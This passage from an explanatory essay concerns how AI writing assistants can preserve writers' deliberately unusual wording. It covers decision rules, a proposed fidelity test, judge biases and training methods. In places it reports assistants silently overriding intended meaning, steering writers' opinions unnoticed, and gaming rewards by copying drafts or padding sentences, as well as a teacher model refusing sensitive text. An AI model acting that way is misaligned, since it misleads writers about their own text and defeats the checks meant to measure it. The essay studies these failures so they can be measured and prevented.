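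Another option is to keep suggestions short, clearly marked and available only on request. *Who Owns the Text?* (Zhang, Bu and Dhillon, 2026) combined all three. Its 176 participants could press a button to have GPT-4o suggest one sentence in grey, which turned black if they accepted it. They still felt less ownership of the assisted texts than of an email they had written alone, by 0.85 to 1.03 points on a seven-point scale. They also found writing with the assistant easier, by about 0.9 points on another seven-point scale. About 30% of the words in the assisted texts came from the model.

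The unassisted text was always an email, while the assisted ones were a proposal and a cover letter, so part of the difference in ownership may come from the type of document. The researchers also didn't test the three precautions separately, so the study can't show whether they helped, only that people still felt less ownership with all three in place.

Half the participants gave the model a sample of their earlier writing, which it used to write a short description of their style. This raised ownership by 0.43 points, and the share of the model's words in their texts rose by about five percentage points. Without a sample, the model tended to suggest stock phrases such as "leverage my technical expertise and innovative mindset", sometimes with more confidence than the rest of the letter supported. Matching a writer's style can make a suggestion feel like her own even when it says something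 she didn't mean, and she could find that harder to catch than corporate boilerplate.

*Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (Arnold and Kim, 2025) proposes designs that make the writer take part in every step. These designs aim for a low "amplification ratio", which compares the information in the software's output with the information in the person's input. Asking a chatbot for a whole essay has a high ratio, because a short request determines very little of what the essay will say.

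In the first design, the writer asks a chatbot for a revision and then types its reply herself while the model predicts the next few words. Arnold and Kim imagine an editor called Alex who wants a more engaging introduction to a Wikipedia article about a book on thinking. The model suggests "a revolutionary", "an innovative" and "a groundbreaking". All three are exaggerations, so Alex rereads the article to work out what is interesting about the book, and types "a structured" instead. Alex could more easily have accepted "groundbreaking" without thinking if it had appeared in a finished paragraph.

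The second design highlights words the writer might want to reconsider and shows a hint when she points at one, but she has to make the edit herself. Arnold, Kim and a few others found both designs useful for small edits but not larger revisions. They haven't tested the designs formally, and they acknowledge that a writer could still tap through the predictions without much thought.

In *Ai.llude*, Zhou and Sterman (2024) made some AI suggestions unusable as they stood. Twenty-seven creative writers worked on short stories with GPT-3.5 Turbo and could request either a fluent continuation or a string of four unrelated fragments, such as a plot event and a detail about the setting. They kept an average of 60% of the words in the fluent continuations but only 16% of those in the fragments, and made nearly twice as many edits to the fragments. Some saved a fragment for later in the story or took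 only its idea.

The figure is low partly because of the design, since four unrelated fragments can't all stay in a coherent paragraph. It shows that people rewrote the suggestions, but not that they kept their own ideas, because a writer can reword a fragment completely and still follow its plot. Suggestions can also be too awkward. An early version without punctuation or capital letters took too much effort to read, so Zhou and Sterman dropped it. Rough text makes most sense when the writer wants ideas, and it wouldn't help someone fixing a typo in a work email.

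### The case for correcting more

An assistant that protects every odd word will leave real errors in the text. Consider 100 doubtful words, of which 95 are slips and five are intentional. Under the original penalties, the total is 95 for keeping them all, 100 for correcting them all, and 30 for asking about each one. But few people would answer 100 questions about one document. The tenth question is probably more annoying than the first, and by the thirtieth the writer may be clicking "yes" without reading, so the assistant would again change intentional words without the writer noticing.

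Many people also want conventional prose. Someone writing to a landlord in her second language may be glad to swap an odd phrase for the usual one, even if she typed the odd one deliberately. If the penalty for a wrong correction is only 2 for her, correcting all 100 words has a total penalty of 10, a third of the penalty for asking. Under the rule, the assistant should then correct any word that is more than 85% likely to be a slip. A high penalty for overwriting suits people with something unusual to say, but an assistant that applies it to everyone is making an assumption about what writers want, as is one that always normalizes.

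The objection is strongest against an assistant that asks about everything. An assistant following the cautious rule still corrects obvious slips silently, because almost everyone who types "teh" means "the". It can also save its questions and ask the few most important ones together, or drop a question that the writer ignores, as LookOut did.

Writers can choose how the assistant handles the remaining cases. LookOut let people set the costs, or the two thresholds, themselves. A writing assistant could offer "keep my wording" and "make it sound standard" as settings for each document, since the same person may want one for a poem and the other for a tax letter. One reason to make the default cautious is that a writer will notice if she gets too many questions and can turn them off, but she may never find out that an edit removed her idea.

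### Flagging a likely factual mistake

The choice is different when the doubt is about a fact. When a writer dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1988, the assistant can be almost certain the date is wrong without knowing whether she meant to type it.

When an assistant flags a possible error, it should leave the sentence unchanged and put the evidence beside it. If a writer dates the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1988, the assistant could comment, "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989. Is 1988 intentional?" This identifies the claim in doubt and gives her a fact she can check. The assistant shouldn't add "reportedly" or "around" to her sentence, which would make the claim vaguer without making it true. If she replies that the date is intentional, the assistant should remember this and not ask again when 1988 appears in the next chapter.

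Leaving the change to the writer also avoids introducing errors elsewhere in the text. If she goes on to write "thirty years later, in 2018", correcting only the first date would make the interval wrong. She knows which dates depend on each other, or can at least decide whether to rework the passage.

Predictions and opinions need different treatment from factual errors. A student who writes that car insurance "may eventually fade" has made a forecast that most people would reject, but no reference book can show that it is wrong. An assistant asked to check facts therefore has nothing to flag, and replacing the forecast with a milder one would override the student's judgment. If the student asks for criticism, the assistant could give the opposing argument.

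The higher the stakes, the more readily an assistant should raise a doubt. In Reason's example, a physician writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. Leaving the error might count as a loss of 1,000 on the earlier scale, and asking about it as a loss of 0.3, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of a slip is above 0.03%. Wrongly changing a correct dose could be just as dangerous. If that loss is also 1,000, the assistant would have to be more than 99.97% sure of a slip before correcting the figure itself, so in practice it should nearly always ask.

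## How to measure fidelity to unusual meaning

An assistant can follow a sensible rule for when to keep, correct or ask, and still fail because its probabilities are wrong. To measure how often it fails, researchers need a record of what writers meant, which they can't recover from the finished text. The test below is a proposal, but published studies have used several of its parts.

### The test, step by step

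1. Writers produce drafts with spelling correction and predictions switched off. Some of them should have unusual things to say, such as poets and researchers, and others should be writing routine emails.
2. Before any assistant sees a draft, researchers pick phrases from it, and the writer notes in plain words what she meant by each. For "the grief was punctual", she might put "it came at the same time every day". She lists her slips on a separate copy and leaves them in the draft.
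3. The assistant receives the draft with a request that people really make, such as "fix the punctuation" or "make this clearer". It never sees the notes. If it asks a question or offers an alternative, the writer responds as she normally would.
4. The writer compares the result with her notes and decides whether each meaning survived.
5. Blind readers get a passage and a note, and decide whether the passage expresses what the note describes. They don't know whether the passage comes from the original draft, the writer's own revision or the assistant.

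Researchers choose the phrases because writers would tend to pick the ones they are proud of and then pay extra attention to them. Some readers should get a false note, such as "the grief was intense", because people who see only the true note may read it into any passage about grief. Readers also need to judge the original draft. If only 70% of them find the writer's meaning in her own words, an edited version in which 68% find it has lost very little. An edit that raises the figure has made an obscure phrase clearer and should get credit.

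Including slips in the drafts keeps an assistant from scoring well by changing nothing. The slips should be ones that writers actually made, because random letter swaps would miss cases like a writer typing "palpable" out of habit when they meant "punctual". Writers overlook some of their own slips, so a proofreader should also read the draft and ask the writer about doubtful words, without suggesting replacements.

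### Three rates

The results give three rates:

- preservation rate = intended meanings that survive ÷ intended meanings tested
- false-correction rate = intended wordings that the assistant changes unasked ÷ intended wordings tested
- missed-slip rate = slips still wrong in the final text ÷ slips in the draft

False corrections and loss of meaning can occur separately. If a writer asks only for punctuation fixes and the assistant changes her wording to "the grief kept to a timetable", it has made a false correction but preserved her meaning. If she asks it to continue her sentence and it writes about heavy sorrow, it has lost her meaning without changing any of her words. The false-correction rate doesn't apply to full rewrites.

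An assistant that changes nothing preserves every meaning and makes no false corrections, but it misses every slip. One that replaces every improbable word misses few slips but loses many meanings. An assistant could also score perfectly on all three rates by asking about every word, so researchers should also report the number of questions per thousand words.

The usual scores for grammar correctors rely on precision, which depends on how many slips the text contains. Suppose an assistant fixes 90% of slips and wrongly changes 1% of intended words. In a text with 1,000 intended words and 10 slips, it makes nine right changes and ten wrong ones, a precision of 47%. With 100 slips, it makes 90 right changes and ten wrong ones, so its precision rises to 90% although its false-correction rate is still 1%.

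*CLFEC* (2026), a benchmark for correcting Chinese professional writing, includes a measure similar to the false-correction rate. It gives models error-free text and counts their edits per 100 characters, which should be zero. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 1.154 edits per 100 characters with one method of looking up reference material, and 0.391 when it worked as an agent. The measure doesn't distinguish swapping in a harmless synonym from reversing a claim.

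### Results by band of surprisal

Suppose an assistant preserves 98% of ordinary meanings and 70% of unusual ones, and 2% of the meanings tested are unusual. Its overall preservation rate is:

0.98 × 98% + 0.02 × 70% = 97.4%

The overall score looks excellent, yet the assistant loses three in ten of the unusual meanings. An update could raise that score while causing the assistant to lose more of them. If the share of ordinary meanings preserved rose to 98.5% and the share of unusual ones fell to 50%, the overall score would be 97.5%.

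Researchers should therefore sort phrases into bands by surprisal and report every rate for each band. The table extends the example to 10,000 intended phrases and 500 slips, with the boundary at 12 bits, a probability of about 1 in 4,000. All the figures are invented.

| Surprisal of the typed words | Intended phrases | Preservation rate | False-correction rate | Slips | Missed-slip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
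| Below 12 bits | 9,800 | 98% | 3% | 50 | 60% |
| 12 bits or more | 200 | 70% | 35% | 450 | 4% |
| All | 10,000 | 97.4% | 3.6% | 500 | 9.6% |

This assistant relies too heavily on its prior. It changes many improbable words that writers intended and leaves most mistakes uncorrected when they look ordinary, but the bottom row doesn't show either problem.

In the table, the assistant loses 196 ordinary meanings and only 60 unusual ones, so a developer who wanted to reduce the total would start with the ordinary ones. But the losses fall unevenly on writers. Someone who sends routine emails loses one meaning in 50, while a poet whose phrases are mostly in the upper band loses nearly a third of what she wanted to say.

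A random sample of 200 phrases would contain only about four unusual ones, too few to tell 70% fidelity from 95%. With 200 unusual phrases, the margin of error around 70% is about six percentage points, but finding that many at random would take 10,000 phrases. Evaluators can do less work by seeking out unusual phrases deliberately, then weighting the bands by their true frequency if they need an overall figure.

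Surprisal is an imperfect way to sort meanings. Averaging it over a phrase would hide how surprising "punctual" is among the predictable words around it, so the band should depend on the most surprising word. Even then, a rare name such as Cordelia can put an ordinary sentence in the upper band, while a student's forecast that car insurance "may eventually fade" may stay in the lower band because it makes an unusual claim in common words. It would help to sort the meanings a second time, using people's estimates of how many others writing on the subject would make the same claim.

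### Why another model should compute the surprisal

If each assistant's own probabilities defined the bands, each would face a different test. Suppose "punctual" after "the grief was" has a surprisal of 17 bits for one assistant and 9 bits for another that was trained on more poetry. The phrase would count as unusual for the first assistant but ordinary for the second. Training a model to expect such phrases would also move them out of the upper band. Only phrases to which the model still gave a low probability would remain, so its score in that band might not improve at all.

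Preference training also changes a model's probabilities, so 12 bits from a chatbot doesn't mean the same as 12 bits from a pretrained model. And companies don't always let outsiders see a commercial model's probabilities.

A fixed, openly available pretrained model avoids most of these problems. It should come from a different developer than the assistant and be run on the writer's original draft. A second model can show whether the bands depend on the choice of the first, although both will have been trained on much the same text. Arnold and colleagues measured predictability with the same model that powered their keyboard. This made sense for studying that keyboard's influence, but it would not rank several keyboards fairly. An assistant's own surprisal is still useful for explaining failures that the test finds.

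### Automatic instruments

Human judgements are slow and expensive, so developers want software to decide whether the writer's meaning was preserved. The table lists an error that each available measure, including the writer's own rating, can make.

| Instrument | What it uses | Possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words shared by the draft and the edit | Prefers "the grief was palpable" to "her sorrow always came on time" |
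| Embedding distance | Numerical summaries of both texts | Barely registers "perks" and "cons" trading places |
| Entailment test | Whether each text implies the other | Rejects a faithful paraphrase of a metaphor |
| EditLens | Signs of AI editing in the final text | Gives a low score to a small edit that reverses a claim |
| Model judge | Both texts and a question about them | Approves the more familiar wording |
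| Writer's rating | The text and her memory of what she meant | Approves a meaning she has since adopted |

Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2025), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Style and Attribute Transfer Metrics*, built a test that shows the weakness of word overlap. They collected 500 rewrites in pairs. One rewrite in each pair kept the content but changed the style a lot, and the other stayed closer to the original wording but contained a factual error. In one erroneous rewrite of a headline, the president of China had lunch with "the Brazilian first lady" instead of the Brazilian president. Many similarity measures showed no correlation with human judgements on these rewrites.

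The same measures had done reasonably well on older test sets. Pauli and colleagues suspect this was partly because good rewrites in those sets tended to be good in every respect, so a measure could appear to track content while tracking some other quality. People had much less trouble with the new test. Three raters judged each rewrite, and their agreement on whether the content survived was 0.768, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

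Embeddings do better than word overlap on some tasks, according to *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025), but they can miss small changes that matter. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence reporting that additional funding "may be available". Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so by this measure the opposite claim was closer than the near-synonym.

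*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger test that made single changes to English sentences by adding a negation, swapping who did what to whom, substituting an opposite or replacing a word with a broader one, such as "penguin" with "bird". An embedding model passed if it placed a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. No model passed every time, and negation was the easiest change to detect. When the altered sentence sat inside a paragraph, accuracy fell by about 15% in one collection and 16% in another. Working across languages made the task harder than comparing two English drafts, but the effect of length suggests that a single score may be unreliable for a whole essay, and comparing sentence by sentence should help.

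An entailment test uses a model to estimate whether one statement follows from another. If two texts each follow from the other, they mean roughly the same thing. The test can catch a lost hedge, because "America is not ready" implies "perhaps America is not ready" but the reverse doesn't hold. It can also catch a lost detail, because lighting earthen lamps at Diwali implies celebrating a festival, but not the other way round.

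Michail and colleagues used a two-way entailment test to discard altered sentences whose meaning hadn't changed. When they inspected 200 of the remaining pairs from each of their three collections, at least 99% were valid, so the test was nearly always right when it found a difference between these sentences. The inspection can't show how many real differences the test missed, because the researchers had already discarded those pairs. Metaphors are also a problem, because it isn't clear what follows from "the grief was punctual", and a program that takes it literally may find that nothing in a good paraphrase follows from it.

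Pauli and colleagues suggest a score that allows for the change the writer requested. A language model reads the original and estimates the probability of each word of the rewrite under three instructions: change the style as requested, paraphrase, and repeat. The score is the average over all words of

log max(p_style, p_paraphrase, p_repeat)

A word lowers the score only if it is unlikely under all three instructions. "Punctual" would score well because a model told to repeat the sentence should assign it a high probability. But "palpable" might wrongly score well too, if the model's prior is strong enough to make it look like a plausible paraphrase. Pauli and colleagues didn't test the method on deliberately strange wording.

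### EditLens and the amount of editing

Sometimes only the edited text is available, as when researchers study published articles. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained a model called EditLens to estimate how much an AI had edited a text. They took human writing from before 2022, had three commercial models edit it under a wide range of instructions, and measured the difference between each original and its edited version. EditLens learned to predict that difference from the edited version alone. It sorted texts into human, AI-edited and AI-generated with about 90% accuracy.

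The researchers also ran 197 human texts through nine standard commands in Grammarly, a commercial writing assistant. "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" produced the highest. A developer could use such scores to check that a proofreading button edits lightly.

The score doesn't show whether an edit preserved the meaning. One of the two measures that Thai and colleagues used for training counts how many phrases in the edited text have a close match in the original, so an edit that only deletes words counts as no change. They also labelled very small edits as human. An assistant could therefore remove every "perhaps" from an essay and still get a low score.

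EditLens may also respond to habits of AI prose that have little to do with what the writer meant. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" about 21 times as often.

*MixDetect* (2026) estimates AI editing word by word, measuring separately how much of the text the AI changed and how heavily it changed those parts. These estimates could direct human readers to the passages most worth checking, but the proposed test doesn't need them because researchers have the writer's draft and can find every change by comparing it with the edited version.

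### Model judges and shared taste

A model judge reads both texts and answers a question about them, so it can address meaning, which EditLens can't. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* found that GPT-4's judgments of content agreed with people's more closely than traditional measures did, though a Llama model tended to do worse. The wording of the question also matters. Kaliutau's judges approved far fewer altered passages when given a checklist of things to examine.

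The harder problem is that a judge may share the assistant's taste. It could then approve replacing the writer's "punctual" with a smooth "palpable" for the same reason the assistant made the change.

Using a judge from another company may not remove the bias towards AI-written text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyses an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of products, scientific papers and films. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Models favoured their own descriptions over those of other models by only 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The results suggest that models prefer model prose in general, although these were older models, and they were choosing products, papers and films rather than checking edits.

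Familiarity may be part of the explanation. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that a judge's preferences had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with perplexity, so the judge mildly favoured likelier text. The comparisons were between answers in different languages, but the same preference would count against faithful versions of unusual meanings, which are usually less likely.

Averaging the ratings of a panel of judges doesn't remove a preference they all share, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out. In its example of a shared habit, model judges' ratings of how wordy an answer was had a correlation of 0.87 with the answer's length, compared with 0.44 for human raters.

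Labels and order cause further errors that are easier to prevent. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models rated their own work an average of 5.16 on one scale when it was correctly labeled as theirs and 4.60 when it was labeled as another model's. They rated other models' work 5.09 when it was falsely labeled as their own and 4.52 when it was labeled correctly. The label changed the average by more than half a point, while the real author hardly affected it. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) also found that judges scored texts lower under a model's name than under a human's. In the runs where Żatuchin could check, the order of the two descriptions typically decided about 40% of the choices. A fidelity test should therefore hide who wrote each version and show every pair in both orders.

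The judge should also answer a narrow question, such as "Does this passage express what the note describes?", because "Which version is better?" leaves more room for its own taste. Researchers can compare its answers with those of the writers and readers on a sample of cases. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses a similar check, measuring a judge's bias by how far its scores for its own answers exceed a trusted standard. Researchers need to compare the judge with people separately for each band of surprisal. Otherwise, if the judge agreed with people on 95% of ordinary phrases and 70% of unusual ones, the average would hide its failure on the unusual ones, just as it hid the assistant's.

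### When the writer's intention changes

Only the writer knows what she meant, but her rating at the end is not enough. She may see the assistant's "palpable", decide that it is what she had in mind, and sincerely report that nothing was lost. In the experiments on social media and the death penalty, suggestions shifted people's opinions, and most of them didn't notice. Unlike blind readers, who don't know what she meant, the writer may also read her meaning into a passage that no longer contains it.

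The note written before the help began records the writer's first intention, but people also change their minds when they write alone. A control group without help shows how often that happens. Researchers randomly assign writers to work with or without the assistant, give both groups the same time, and ask everyone for a second note at the end. If the second note contradicted the first in 12% of cases without help and 30% with it, the assistant would account for about 18 of those 30 percentage points.

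Researchers can compare the final text with both notes. If it matches the second but not the first, the writer is satisfied with a meaning she didn't start with. That may be an improvement, so it shouldn't automatically count as an override, but a high rate in the assisted group alone is evidence of steering. The control group also gives a baseline for slips, since people find some when they reread their own drafts.

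The method is weakest for inline suggestions, which can appear before the writer has a definite idea to note down. Asking her to write a note first may settle an idea that the suggestion would otherwise have changed. In such cases, researchers can only compare a group that gets suggestions with one that doesn't, for example by counting how many people in each describe grief in terms of time.

*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (2026) compared style in this way. Participants wrote one text unaided and edited an AI draft of another to sound like themselves. Their edits brought the draft closer to their own style, but it remained more similar to AI text than to their unaided writing. A writer can still say what she meant in an AI-like style, so a test of fidelity also has to compare meaning.

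### Published parts and missing ones

Several studies supply parts of the test. *Voice Under Revision* (2026), for example, had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrite 300 personal stories under three requests. Asking the models to preserve the writer's voice made their changes to style smaller, but the changes mostly went in the same direction. The table lists this and other studies, along with what a test of unusual meaning would need to add.

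| Existing part | Where it appears | What the proposed test adds |
|---|---|---|
| Edits to error-free text | *CLFEC* | Wording that is strange on purpose |
| The writer's own revision as a comparison | Abdulhai and colleagues, using *ArgRewrite* essays | Notes of what each writer meant |
| Unaided writing by the same people | *Can You Make It Sound Like You?* | A comparison of meaning |
| Human ratings of whether content survived | Pauli and colleagues | Changes that assistants make unprompted |
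| Several requests for the same texts | *Voice Under Revision* | Real slips for the assistant to fix |
| Damage over many rounds of editing | Laban and colleagues | Ordinary polishing, which nobody can reverse exactly |
| Explicit instructions that oppose habit | *Inverse IFEval* | Unusual meanings that no instruction points out |

Four parts of this method are proposals: the notes written before any help, the mixture of real slips and deliberate oddities in the same drafts, the three rates for each band of surprisal, and the rule that a model judge's agreement with people must be shown separately for unusual phrases.

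The test's builders will also have to keep part of it private. Once drafts are public, later models may learn from them, and an assistant could keep "the grief was punctual" only because the phrase was in its training data. The model that computes surprisal could learn the phrase too, which would lower its score into the ordinary band. New drafts from new writers would avoid both problems, but each batch would need its own notes and readers.

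## How to train an assistant to keep unusual meaning

Developers can use drafts with writers' notes both to train an assistant and to test it, as long as they use different drafts for each. Instructions alone don't seem to be enough. In *Voice Under Revision*, asking models to preserve the writer's voice made their shifts in style smaller but mostly didn't change their direction.

Researchers have tried changing the training examples, the reward, the decoding, what the assistant learns from each writer, and how it handles conversations. They tested these changes on related tasks such as grammar correction, and none of the experiments below used phrases that writers had confirmed were deliberate. A test with altered proverbs comes closest.

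### Examples that separate slips from oddities

A training pair consists of a draft and the edit the assistant should make. If the draft reads "The grief was punctual, like a letter form the bank", the right edit changes only "form" to "from". The training examples need to include both slips and deliberate oddities, because a model trained only on slips would learn to fix odd text, and one trained only on deliberate oddities would learn to fix nothing.

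If every slip in a mixed training set is a misspelling and every deliberate oddity is a strange adjective, the model can learn to fix spelling and ignore adjectives. It would then miss a "palpable" that the writer typed out of habit, and correct words that a novelist misspelled on purpose in a child's letter. Matched pairs, in which the same wording is a mistake in one example and deliberate in the other, reduce this risk. For example, "form" needs correcting in "I kept a letter form my brother", but may be intended in "I kept a letter form my brother carved" if the brother makes printing type.

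The writer has to approve the target edits, because another person or model may normalize phrases that she meant. *CSRP* (Tian, Zhou and Lan, 2026), a study of Chinese text correction, used the model Qwen-Plus as a teacher although it severely overcorrected. The study avoided this problem by giving Qwen-Plus both the faulty sentence and the known correction, and having it write only the reasoning that connects them. Annotators judged 95.2% of 1,000 sampled explanations faithful. A developer could do the same with a writer's draft, her note and her approved edit, so that the teacher explains why "punctual" stays.

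Qwen-Plus also refused to process sentences with sensitive content, so the training set excluded them. Similar refusals could remove some of the unusual writing that an assistant most needs in its training data.

Developers can also make examples of bad edits. *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth, 2026) did this by reversing human revisions that had made sentences more fluent. For unusual meaning, a developer could replace each confirmed phrase with the model's most probable alternative and label the replacement as wrong.

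*Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* reports that well-prepared data or a suitable training schedule can produce a good minimal-edit model without a special training method. But its evidence comes from correcting ordinary errors, which rarely requires recognizing that a strange phrase is intentional.

### Removing the bonus for typical text

When a reward comes from human preferences, it may include the bonus for familiar text described earlier, α log p_ref(y). A developer could subtract an estimate of it:

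corrected reward = r(y) − a log p_ref(y)

The exponent on the reference model's odds then becomes γ = 1 + (α − a)/β. In the earlier example, α equals β, and training raises the odds in favour of a familiar phrasing from 9 to 1 to 81 to 1. If a equals α, the odds return to 9 to 1. If a is twice α, the two phrasings become equally likely. If a is three times α, the odds are 9 to 1 in favour of the unfamiliar phrasing.

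An overestimate therefore rewards strangeness for its own sake. A model could raise its score by replacing plain words with rare ones, which would be as unfaithful to the writer as the reverse.

A reward may also favour more than one kind of familiarity. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tests whether reward models prefer particular models' styles by comparing a text's probability under one model with its probability under a panel of others. Its results suggest that reward models may favour recognizable model styles over quality. Subtracting the probability under a single reference model would not necessarily remove that preference.

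Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, tested a related correction. They started with a model trained on good writing and rewarded it for words to which it already gave a high probability. They proved that, with nothing to counterbalance it, this reward is highest when the model always picks the most probable word. Their corrected reward for each word is:

log p_s + k × (1 − p_s)^λ × log(p_s / p_b)

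p_s is the word's probability after training on good writing, and p_b is its probability before. The last factor is positive for words the training made more likely. The middle factor shrinks the correction for words that are already almost certain. k and λ are settings.

Suppose k and λ are both 1. A word whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.2 scores −0.5 with the correction and −1.6 without it. A word whose probability stayed at 0.9 scores −0.1 either way. The correction narrows the gap between the two words, but the predictable one still scores higher.

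On the literature and arts section of a writing benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B scored 63.1 after training on good examples, 64.6 after further training with the uncorrected reward, and 67.8 with the corrected one. With the correction term alone, the score fell to 60.1. The pull towards probable text also seems to keep the writing coherent, so a developer can't simply remove it.

Language models did the scoring, and they may favour prose written by models. The task was also to write new text rather than edit someone else's. An editing version could use a model trained on edits that writers had approved. The correction would then favour whatever that training had made more likely, such as leaving "punctual" unchanged.

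### Rewarding preserved meaning

A reward without a typicality bias still gives the assistant no information about what the writer meant. In *RLDE*, Parkar, Marimuthu and colleagues (2026) trained an editor to make text more readable, improve its grammar and lower its perplexity. Editors trained on readability can raise their scores by deleting words, so the researchers added penalties for changing the text's length and for moving its embedding too far from the original's. By their measure, the editor preserved 93% of the meaning with the embedding penalty and 62% without it.

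The perplexity reward is a problem for unusual intentions because removing surprising words increases it. With the earlier invented figures, replacing "punctual" with "palpable" lowers that word's surprisal by 11 bits. In a ten-word sentence, that lowers the average by 1.1 bits per word and cuts perplexity by more than half. For comparison, the whole editing process in the experiment cut perplexity by 38% on average. The embedding might barely change after the swap, so this reward could train the editor to make the override that the penalty is supposed to prevent. The training texts were essays by people learning English, so the 93% doesn't show what would happen to a poet's draft.

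Ziegenbein and colleagues rewarded individual edits. Their task was to make rude, overemotional or unclear arguments more appropriate. An edit passed if the new sentence was close enough in meaning to the old one, was at least as fluent, and followed a pattern of additions and deletions typical of human editors. The table shows the results of training Llama 3.1 8B with different rewards.

| Reward | Edits that kept the meaning | Edits that kept fluency | Edits that passed all three tests | Arguments made appropriate |
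|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 82% | 66% | 54% | 40% |
| Appropriateness only | 66% | 49% | 32% | 90% |
| Appropriateness and meaning | 95% | 37% | 35% | 77% |
| Appropriateness and fluency | 61% | 87% | 39% | 79% |
| Appropriateness and all three tests | 92% | 76% | 67% | 42% |

The model did poorly on whatever the reward left out. When the reward included all three tests, the model made better edits but fixed far fewer arguments than when the reward covered only appropriateness. The same classifiers supplied the reward and most of these scores, so the scores may overstate how well the method works. Human raters saw a smaller improvement, scoring similarity of meaning at 4.29 out of 5 before training and 4.41 after.

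The researchers then ran the trained editor on its own output for 11 rounds. Individual edits stayed fairly close to the sentences they changed, but the arguments as a whole drifted from the originals towards what the researchers call "a generic state of appropriateness". Yet raters ranked the version from the eleventh round first in 82% of comparisons.

The raters hadn't written the arguments and were asked which version was better overall. If a developer used their choices as a reward, training would encourage the drift. A fidelity reward should therefore compare each version with the writer's first draft, not with the previous round's version, and rely on what the writer said she meant.

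An assistant can also exploit a reward based on writers' notes. If readers check whether a passage expresses "it came at the same time every day", the assistant can score well by writing "the grief was punctual, meaning that it came at the same time every day". This keeps the meaning but spoils the sentence by explaining it. The reward also has to discourage additions that the writer didn't request.

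### Penalizing changes nobody asked for

A penalty for unrequested changes can favor copying the draft unchanged. Under the earlier penalties of 1 for a missed slip and 20 for overwriting a deliberate phrase, a model that copies a draft containing ten slips receives a penalty of 10, while one that fixes all ten but overwrites one deliberate phrase receives 20. A model could therefore settle on copying before it learns to tell slips from deliberate phrases.

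*SAGE* (2025) describes this problem in software that rewrites search queries. The model learned to copy the original queries because they already worked well enough to earn the reward. The researchers then subtracted a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the output was identical to the input. The same penalty would discourage a writing assistant from leaving sentences unchanged, even when nothing was wrong with them.

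Tian and colleagues made the reward for copying depend on whether the sentence needed correcting. If it was already right, the model earned 2 points for leaving it alone and lost 2 for any change. For faulty sentences, they used edit distance, d, which is the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another. If S is the original sentence, P the model's version and G the right correction, then:

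improvement = [d(S,G) − d(P,G)] / d(S,G)

efficiency = [d(S,G) − d(P,G)] / d(S,P)

A nearly perfect correction earns 10 points. A partial improvement earns 2 + 5 × improvement × efficiency. A version loses 3 points if it is no closer to the right correction than the original was. The table applies these rules to a sentence with two wrong characters.

| What the model does | Improvement | Efficiency | Reward |
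|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes both | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Fixes one | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Fixes both and makes one needless change | 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.8 |
| Fixes both and makes two needless changes | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| Copies the sentence | 0 | 0 | −3 |

On a test of grammar correction, training with this reward raised precision from 48.7% to 57.2%, while recall stayed at about 36%. Part of the gain came from the extra data, which raised precision to 52.2% when used as ordinary training examples. The steady recall shows the model didn't just stop editing, although it missed almost two thirds of the errors both before and after.

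The method depends on who supplies the right correction. If a proofreader has changed "punctual" to "palpable", the model gets 10 points for the override. Edit distance also doesn't measure meaning, so a needless "not" is penalized no more than any other three letters and a space.

Some researchers have tried to train models without known corrections. *VAA-CSEC* (2026) describes CEC-Zero, a system that groups a model's candidate corrections and bases the reward on their consensus. This makes sense for common spelling errors, but like majority voting over edits, it favors replacing an unusual phrase when most candidates replace it.

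### Giving the draft more weight in decoding

Developers can also change how the software picks words, without retraining the model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding, which compares the model's probabilities with and without a piece of context. For an editor, the context would be the writer's draft. The score for each possible next word or phrase is:

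p(with the draft)^(1+α) / p(without the draft)^α

Here α sets the strength of the adjustment and is unrelated to typicality bias. When α is 0, decoding works as usual. The table gives an invented example with α set to 0.5.

| Candidate | Probability with the draft | Probability without it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The writer's phrase | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.3^1.5 / 0.001^0.5 ≈ 5.2 |
| A stock phrase | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6^1.5 / 0.5^0.5 ≈ 0.66 |

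Greedy decoding would normally pick the stock phrase, which is twice as probable as the writer's. The adjustment favours the writer's phrase by about 8 to 1 because the draft made that phrase 300 times as probable, whereas the stock phrase was likely even without the draft.

The altered proverbs come from a test called MemoTrap. One item asks for a quotation that begins "Better late than" and ends in "early". With ordinary decoding, LLaMA 30B gave the required ending 25.8% of the time, and context-aware decoding raised this to 50.6%. FLAN-T5 11B, which was trained to follow instructions, improved from 82.0% to 88.7%. Current assistants have had far more of that training, so they might gain even less. MemoTrap also gives the model the unusual word, whereas an editor has to notice it in the draft.

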